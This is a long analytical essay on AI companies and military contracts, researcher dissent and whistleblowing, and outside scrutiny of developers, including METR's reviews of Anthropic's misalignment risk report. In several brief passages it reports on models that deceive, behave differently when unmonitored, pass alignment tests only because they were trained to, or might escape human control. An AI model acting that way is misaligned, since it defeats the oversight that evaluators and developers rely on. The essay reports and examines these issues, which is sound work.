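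The argument that AI is unpredictable is also too broad. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The rival models that the Pentagon was buying are black boxes too. If opacity alone made a supplier a risk, the department could exclude any AI company it fell out with.

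The September decision leaves the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling lifts the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case decided in September. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on 20 November while the request was pending, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

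### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. It had banned military uses of its models until January 2024, when it rewrote its policy. By OpenAI's account, the new contract lets the department use its models for "all lawful purposes" but rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording to prohibit intentional surveillance of Americans.

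The contract language OpenAI published was narrower than the company's summary of it. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. According to OpenAI, the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The company put more weight on practical safeguards. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the customer, told his employees that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". Outsiders can't test the safeguards to see who is right.

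Google signed an amendment to an existing contract on 27 April 2026 to cover classified work. The amendment's terms are not public, but IBTimes UK reports that it allows "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance "without human oversight", and states that Google cannot "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

Google and OpenAI both mention the two uses that Anthropic refused, but neither appears to have kept an independent right to forbid them. Google's limit depends on what counts as human oversight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" can now describe someone who presses a button with little idea of why the machine chose the target. OpenAI could have more practical control than Anthropic had, because it runs its own filters and can block a request, which a company can't do once it has handed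 over a finished model. How much more control it has depends on whether the department would tolerate a filter that blocked something lawful.

### Who should decide?

The government holds that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate the Pentagon or cut its budget, whereas a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. The appeals court's majority wrote that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the risks. There is also a practical argument. Michael testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to one of its limits if the department telephoned in real time, but a commander can't count on making that call in a battle. People who admire Anthropic's limits might object if another company refused to help defend an ally because its owner disliked the war.

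The models' makers hold that a company may refuse to supply its product for a use it judges unsafe, even if that use is legal. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can refuse to approve a plane for flying in storms if it has never tested the plane in them. Amodei told the department that Anthropic set its limits because it knew how its models fail, not to second-guess military operations. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

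This defence is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Claude's developers are well placed to judge whether it can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, because that is a technical question. But engineers have no special authority on whether the government should compile profiles of its citizens from data it can lawfully buy, which is mostly a political question. Anthropic can still refuse to take part in surveillance, as any supplier can, but in doing so it is acting more on its values than on its expertise.

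The two principles are compatible as long as the government can buy from another vendor and the company can give up the contract. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its vendor, but objected to the much broader punishment. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company that could lose billions by refusing has little real freedom to refuse. The government would have a stronger case if every leading developer imposed the same limits, because a few executives could then stop an elected government from doing something it had a legal right to do. That was not the case in 2026, when Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors.

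### China and international rules

China has a national policy of combining civilian and military research, called "military-civil fusion". Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the policy has drawn major universities into AI weapons programmes. Chinese researchers can also use foreign models without buying them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that scientists linked to China's army had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce the ban on people who had already downloaded the weights. Days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

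A Chinese company that objected to military work would have less protection than Anthropic, which could sue its government and win a case. This freedom to refuse is one of the differences between the two systems, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that every refusal by an American company helps China. American officials also have reason to worry, because China's army may face fewer refusals.

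International law could set limits that do not depend on companies' voluntary restraint. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

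The choice between a binding treaty and a non-binding text matters for contracts already signed. A developer that has accepted "any lawful use" can no longer set its own limits, but any limits added by law would still apply. If the United States joined a binding treaty against some kinds of autonomous weapon, those uses would become unlawful, and every such contract would stop permitting them. A non-binding text would not change what the contracts allow.

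## What happens when AI researchers object?

Joseph Weizenbaum attacked his colleagues' military research in a 1976 book. They scorned it, but he kept his professorship. Most people who build frontier models today work for companies, where a manager can block their papers, move them to another project or dismiss them. Their influence over their work depends largely on what they can do when they object to it.

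In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously from people who might leave, but once the most critical people have gone, fewer are left to complain. In his account, loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. Hirschman also saw that exit does little to protect people from harms that reach everyone, so a researcher who thinks her employer's AI endangers the public is in just as much danger after she resigns.

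### Google in 2018 and 2026

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

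On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees sent CEO Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The organisers thought nobody could enforce contract terms limiting how the Pentagon used Gemini. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that they also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. Google signed the classified agreement the same day. The letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, but the company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

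*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports current and former employees' explanations for why the second protest failed. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven and is not the article's author, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for making people afraid to object. She also said that staff now find it harder to organise because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had never heard of the deal because Google had not told them. Google could also argue that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how a company might suffer for refusing.

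Many Google employees fear losing their jobs. In July 2026 union leaders gave Pichai a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). But the petition also shows that thousands of workers can still organise, even without the old mailing lists. Fear of layoffs is an especially weak explanation for caution at DeepMind, which has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Staff there had a more specific reason to be careful. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel.

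The evidence best supports a simpler explanation, that Google's leaders had decided before anyone signed. They had dropped the company's promise on weapons in February 2025 and were already supplying Gemini to the Pentagon for unclassified work. In 2018, military AI was a small, new business for Google, and its leaders had no settled policy on it. The second protest was also much smaller, while Google's parent company had grown from about 85,000 employees in early 2018 to more than 180,000 by 2025. The share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%.

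OpenAI's experience suggests that staff can still have some influence when customers join in. Its Pentagon deal in February 2026 led to dissent among employees, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated parts of it. Google's deal attracted much less attention. It is also too early to compare the outcome with Maven's, because Google let that contract lapse in 2018 rather than cancelling it. Google's staff may have more influence when the classified agreement comes up for renewal.

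### The KAIST boycott

In the same month as the Maven letter, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university. KAIST had opened a centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised the boycott. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave the assurance within days, and the signatories called off the boycott.

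Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice, because boycotters leave but offer to return if their demands are met. The boycott of KAIST worked quickly because a university depends on its reputation among foreign researchers, and the signatories were researchers whose opinion mattered to it. They also asked for very little. KAIST kept the centre open and promised not to build autonomous weapons, which it said it had never intended to do, and there was no means of checking the promise.

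The boycott is nevertheless one of the few cases in which AI researchers enforced a rule about military work by threatening a colleague's standing, which is how Merton thought scientists enforce their norms. Foreign professors cannot put comparable pressure on a company that can hire the people it needs and pay for its own research.

### A union at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff hope a union will make them harder to ignore. In May 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as the staff's representatives. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind who voted supported the bid. Only members of that union took part, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff think. Google replied that there had been "no vote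 to unionize". The staff behind the bid want Google to restore its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

Meetings about voluntary recognition did not lead to an agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes between unions and employers, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of staff a union would represent at about 1,000, while Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, puts it at 1,200. Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. As of 1 December the vote had not taken place, but Steinhorn expected it soon. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that another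 union, Prospect, has gained the right to recruit in Google's British offices under a new law.

Even if the union clearly wins recognition, staff might not get a say over military contracts. DeepMind argues that a union could bargain over things like hours and holiday pay, but not over which projects its members work on. British law largely supports the company. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the employer has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but can refuse to discuss anything else. The union's strength would probably come from the demand for researchers. DeepMind worries about losing people it would struggle to replace, so it may give staff some say over projects even though the law doesn't require it to.

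### Timnit Gebru's paper

Managers can reasonably claim the right to choose a company's customers, but they have a weaker claim to decide which research findings the public may read, especially when they hired the researcher to look for problems. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models, which Google was building. The risks included the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding.

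Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. In December the company replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had reached internal reviewers too late and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

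Dean's criticisms may have been fair, since reviewers often make similar ones. But Google's reviewers could stop its staff from publishing a paper anywhere, whereas researchers rejected by one conference can submit to another. The reviewers also worked for a company with a commercial interest in the subject. A conference accepted the paper Dean had criticized, which came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models.

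Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. Pichai apologised for the way Gebru's departure had made some staff doubt their place at the company, but Google did not take her back. In February 2021 it fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had used a program to search her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

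### Agreements never to criticise

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

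In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop suppressing criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

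DeepMind's British contracts also included a lifetime ban on criticism, which drew public attention after Sofia Liguori ignored it. She was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned in October 2026 over military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Liguori had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, describes how she first tried to change the company from inside. She wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also posted news articles in internal channels, and by her account, Google deleted the posts that contained the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. She signed the April letter too. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns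 in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the classified contract, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned.

Her campaign helped to change the rules on criticism, though it ended neither contract. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who had left. Google has also removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), and staff want it removed from old ones too. Steinhorn reports that the company is looking at how to do this. Even if it is not enforced, a ban can still discourage people who cannot afford a lawsuit. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who told the Washington Post, "The reason is to basically intimidate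 people."

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), an internal memo praised the researchers' work and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns.

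The researchers deny any misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked it to withdraw the access once she no longer needed it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

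No outsider has examined the evidence, so there is no good basis for deciding who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and an employee's concern for safety does not excuse every breach. But all three had publicly called for a slower pace of development or raised safety concerns in September. It would help to know whether OpenAI has treated other employees the same way for similar breaches, but the company has not named the policies it had in mind.

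That silence matters whatever the three researchers did. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part" of their jobs. If OpenAI had published the rule and described the breach, a safety researcher could still send test results to an outside evaluator and know which details to leave out. Now she has to guess, and sharing less is the safest choice for her career.

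### Should safety researchers leave?

Other researchers left on their own. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that does safety research, so he can offer jobs to some who leave, but he also has an interest in persuading them to do so.

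One reason for safety researchers to leave a company is that they may help it go faster than it should. Their work makes models more useful to customers, and their presence reassures regulators and recruits. Hirschman described another danger in staying, based on an account of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues treated them as official doubters, listened to them and carried on as before. This allowed the doubters to feel that they had done their duty and everyone else to feel that the policy had survived criticism.

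Researchers who stay can study unreleased models and sometimes fix what they find, which outsiders mostly cannot do. If they all left, the companies would probably keep building, with staff who worried less. Researchers can also stay while believing the risks are serious. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk.

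The argument that somebody else would do the job is weaker for these researchers than for most employees, because few people can replace them. But their scarcity gives them influence only if managers believe they might leave. Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal and resigned after it went ahead. A single resignation after a decision does a company little harm. A group that had said in advance what would make its members leave would be harder to ignore, and researchers on either side of the general argument could do this.

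### What holds people back

Leaving is also expensive. Employees usually earn their shares over several years, and if they resign they lose any they have not yet earned. While the company is private, even the shares they own can be hard to sell without its help.

Non-compete terms can make it harder to move to another laboratory. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some senior DeepMind researchers have to spend a year on paid leave before joining a competitor. One former employee called a year "forever in AI". Google says that its contracts follow market standards and that it uses non-competes selectively. California does not enforce them, but British courts do if they consider the terms reasonable. A researcher in London who objects to her employer's policy may therefore have to wait a year before joining a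 rival whose policy she prefers, while a colleague in San Francisco could move at once.

Confidentiality agreements continue to bind employees after they leave. Companies need them to protect trade secrets, but a former employee who is free to call a company reckless may still be unable to publish the test results that made her think so. The public then has to weigh her word against the company's without seeing those results.

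Whistleblower laws override some of these agreements. California wrote one for AI companies, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the European Union extended its Whistleblower Directive to cover breaches of its AI Act.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In force for AI | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
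| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act | The employer or public authorities, and the public in some circumstances |
| Main gaps | Most other staff, contractors, reports to journalists | Dangerous conduct that breaks no rule, military and national security systems |

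The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so the law would not help a researcher who objected to an "any lawful use" contract. The law also requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. But it does not protect employees who report to outside evaluators, so it would probably do little for someone in Korbak's position, even if his account is right. An older state law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or a manager, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

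The European rules protect far more people, and allow them to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But they still depend on a breach of the law, and they don't apply in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, including warnings about dangers to health and safety, even after people leave. Radar Digital points out that it does not cover public criticism in general. Liguori's moral objection to supplying an army would be hard to fit under any of these laws.

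### Objections that stay private

Everyone named here spoke publicly, which makes them unusual. Objecting is less risky for researchers with savings, a strong reputation or another job to go to than for a recent graduate whose visa depends on her employer. Nobody knows how many people at the leading companies have kept a serious concern to themselves. OpenAI's old exit agreements hid some of the evidence, because people who signed them could not reveal that they had.

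The public cases may also make objections look less effective than they are. If a manager quietly cancels an experiment because a researcher thinks it is dangerous, neither has much reason to tell a journalist. Confidential surveys could reveal cases that never become public. When Campbell and colleagues surveyed geneticists about withheld data, they found refusals that no newspaper would have reported. A similar survey could ask AI researchers whether they had held back a safety concern in the past year, and whether raising one had ever changed a decision.

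## Who checks the claims of AI developers?

Researchers at AI companies often cannot publish the faults they know about in their models, so organised scepticism about these companies depends mostly on outsiders. Outsiders are fairly good at finding out what a released model can do, because they can try it, but they have much more trouble finding out whether it is safe.

### Launch posts and system cards

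The first public claims about a new frontier model usually appear in a launch post on the developer's website. The developer's staff choose the benchmarks and list the model's scores next to those of competing models. The same day or soon after, most leading developers publish a system card, their own report on the model's abilities, tests and risks, which can run to over a hundred pages. They sometimes later release a preprint on the methods, though companies now disclose much less technical detail than they used to.

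System cards developed from an academic proposal. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, suggested publishing a short "model card" with every model, stating what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 was far longer and focused on the model's dangers. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish some of this information when they release a frontier model, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

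Some cards are frank. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the evaluator Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it was so ready to deceive. But developers mostly decide what to include and when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its card. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

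If a company submitted a system card to a journal, the editor would send it to several experts outside the company. They could ask for a missing comparison or a weaker conclusion, and the editor could refuse to publish until the authors had dealt with their objections. A system card has no editor, and it often comes out when the product is already on sale.

Peer reviewers rarely rerun experiments, and they take a long time. *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper eight months after the model's release, when the company had already moved on to newer models. Customers try a new model within hours, and competitors have an incentive to expose inflated scores. But neither group can examine a model that a company uses only internally, and ordinary use won't reveal whether a model would behave differently if nothing indicated that it was being monitored.

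An accurate score can also mislead. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers tend to equate rigour with applying methods correctly and beating enough competitors on large benchmarks, and less often demand evidence that a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to. An extreme case is software that tries to infer criminality from photographs of faces. Careful statistics cannot make such work valid, because its premise is false.

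### A leaderboard with private entries

Academics started Chatbot Arena in 2023, and it became the most influential ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into ratings with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. A model rated *A* should beat one rated *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

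*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the Arena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Private testing can raise a score without improving the model. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each measured rating up or down by 10 points. If the company publishes only the highest rating, it will on average be about 20 points too high, even though every vote is genuine.

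The large companies also got more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. To test whether more data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the Arena's share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Such removals make the remaining ratings less reliable, because the formula depends on models meeting comparable opponents.

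LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, rejected much of this. It replied that any developer could submit more models, and that one company's decision to run more tests did not make the ranking unfair to others. It saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. It also objected that the study's simulations assumed the private versions were equally good, when a company that picks the best of several versions may be picking a model that really is better. Finally, it pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions, not the live ranking.

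The last two objections are fair, and they leave it uncertain how much private testing inflated any particular rank. The argument that everyone had the same opportunity is weaker, because Singh and colleagues learned that some companies were testing many versions only when they asked the organisers why their own model was appearing so rarely. They recommend limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time and publishing every result, which would let readers judge how much of a score was luck.

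Meta's conduct had already given a reason for such rules. In April 2025 it advertised second place on LMArena's leaderboard for a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation. When the leaderboard later included the version people could download, that version came 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not followed the leaderboard's policy as expected, and changed the policy.

Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The study fits Merton's expectation that scientists' rivals would do much of the checking. The Arena helped by making many of its votes public. It now has commercial interests too. Its organisers turned it into a company, which raised $100 million in May 2025 and later began selling evaluations to the developers it ranks.

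### What METR could and could not confirm

Anthropic makes its own case for the safety of its models in periodic risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. The section also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

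On 20 October, METR, the non-profit evaluator that featured in Korbak's dispute with OpenAI, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The outside reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will become weaker as models improve.

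The reviewers could not confirm that the models were well aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. That version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

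Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. The company removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. The veto still matters, because readers can't know whether an evaluator with harsher findings could have published them.

An earlier review shows that METR's criticism can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based the claim partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its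 own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It then wrote a second review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

This resembles a journal's request for revisions, except that Anthropic had already released the model. A bad review could embarrass the company, but METR had no power to take the model off sale.

### More access, less to read

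On 15 October Anthropic gave METR much better access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment, a place to work in Anthropic's offices and about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

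METR had already seen a lot of private data for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to find a model's faults before the next model arrives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR interviewed researchers and saw training records and benchmark scores for unreleased models between August and October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

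Part of that estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks varied, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but Brinsa notes that METR gave this little weight. Faster individual work may not speed up research by as much, because someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

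Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

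The October review used only one document and was published in full, while the November study drew on far better evidence, most of which Anthropic would not let METR publish. Closer access therefore makes an evaluator's judgement more reliable but harder for anyone else to test. As with OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, the motive for withholding evidence could be safety, competition or both, and outsiders have only the company's explanation to rely on.

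Access did let METR challenge Anthropic on an important point. The company's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic conceded in the private version that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

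### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

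METR's reviews are better than this criticism suggests, because they contain findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and each expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Accenture could supply the staff that METR lacks. But it also makes money helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on it. Accenture's other business makes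 it hard to be confident that it meets the second condition. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute avoid part of the problem because taxpayers pay for them, but they still need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

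Evaluators lack a reliable test, and better funding would not give them one. Financial auditors have detailed rules for deciding whether a company has reported its profits correctly, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to pass. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, and that companies should publish the evidence so that more people can argue about what it means, which the November redactions prevent.

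### The trust and the founders' share

Directors can see far more than an outside evaluator, and they can dismiss a chief executive. At Anthropic, the shareholders who would normally choose them have little power. Fortune describes two unusual arrangements in the company's October 2026 filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

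The trustees have less financial reason than ordinary shareholders to favour growth over safety. The founders' share also protects the company from investors who might want it to release models faster. But if the founders are wrong, no other shareholders can outvote them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial motive. They can do so without losing the vote, however, and so keep control of a company in which they own very little. Their control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

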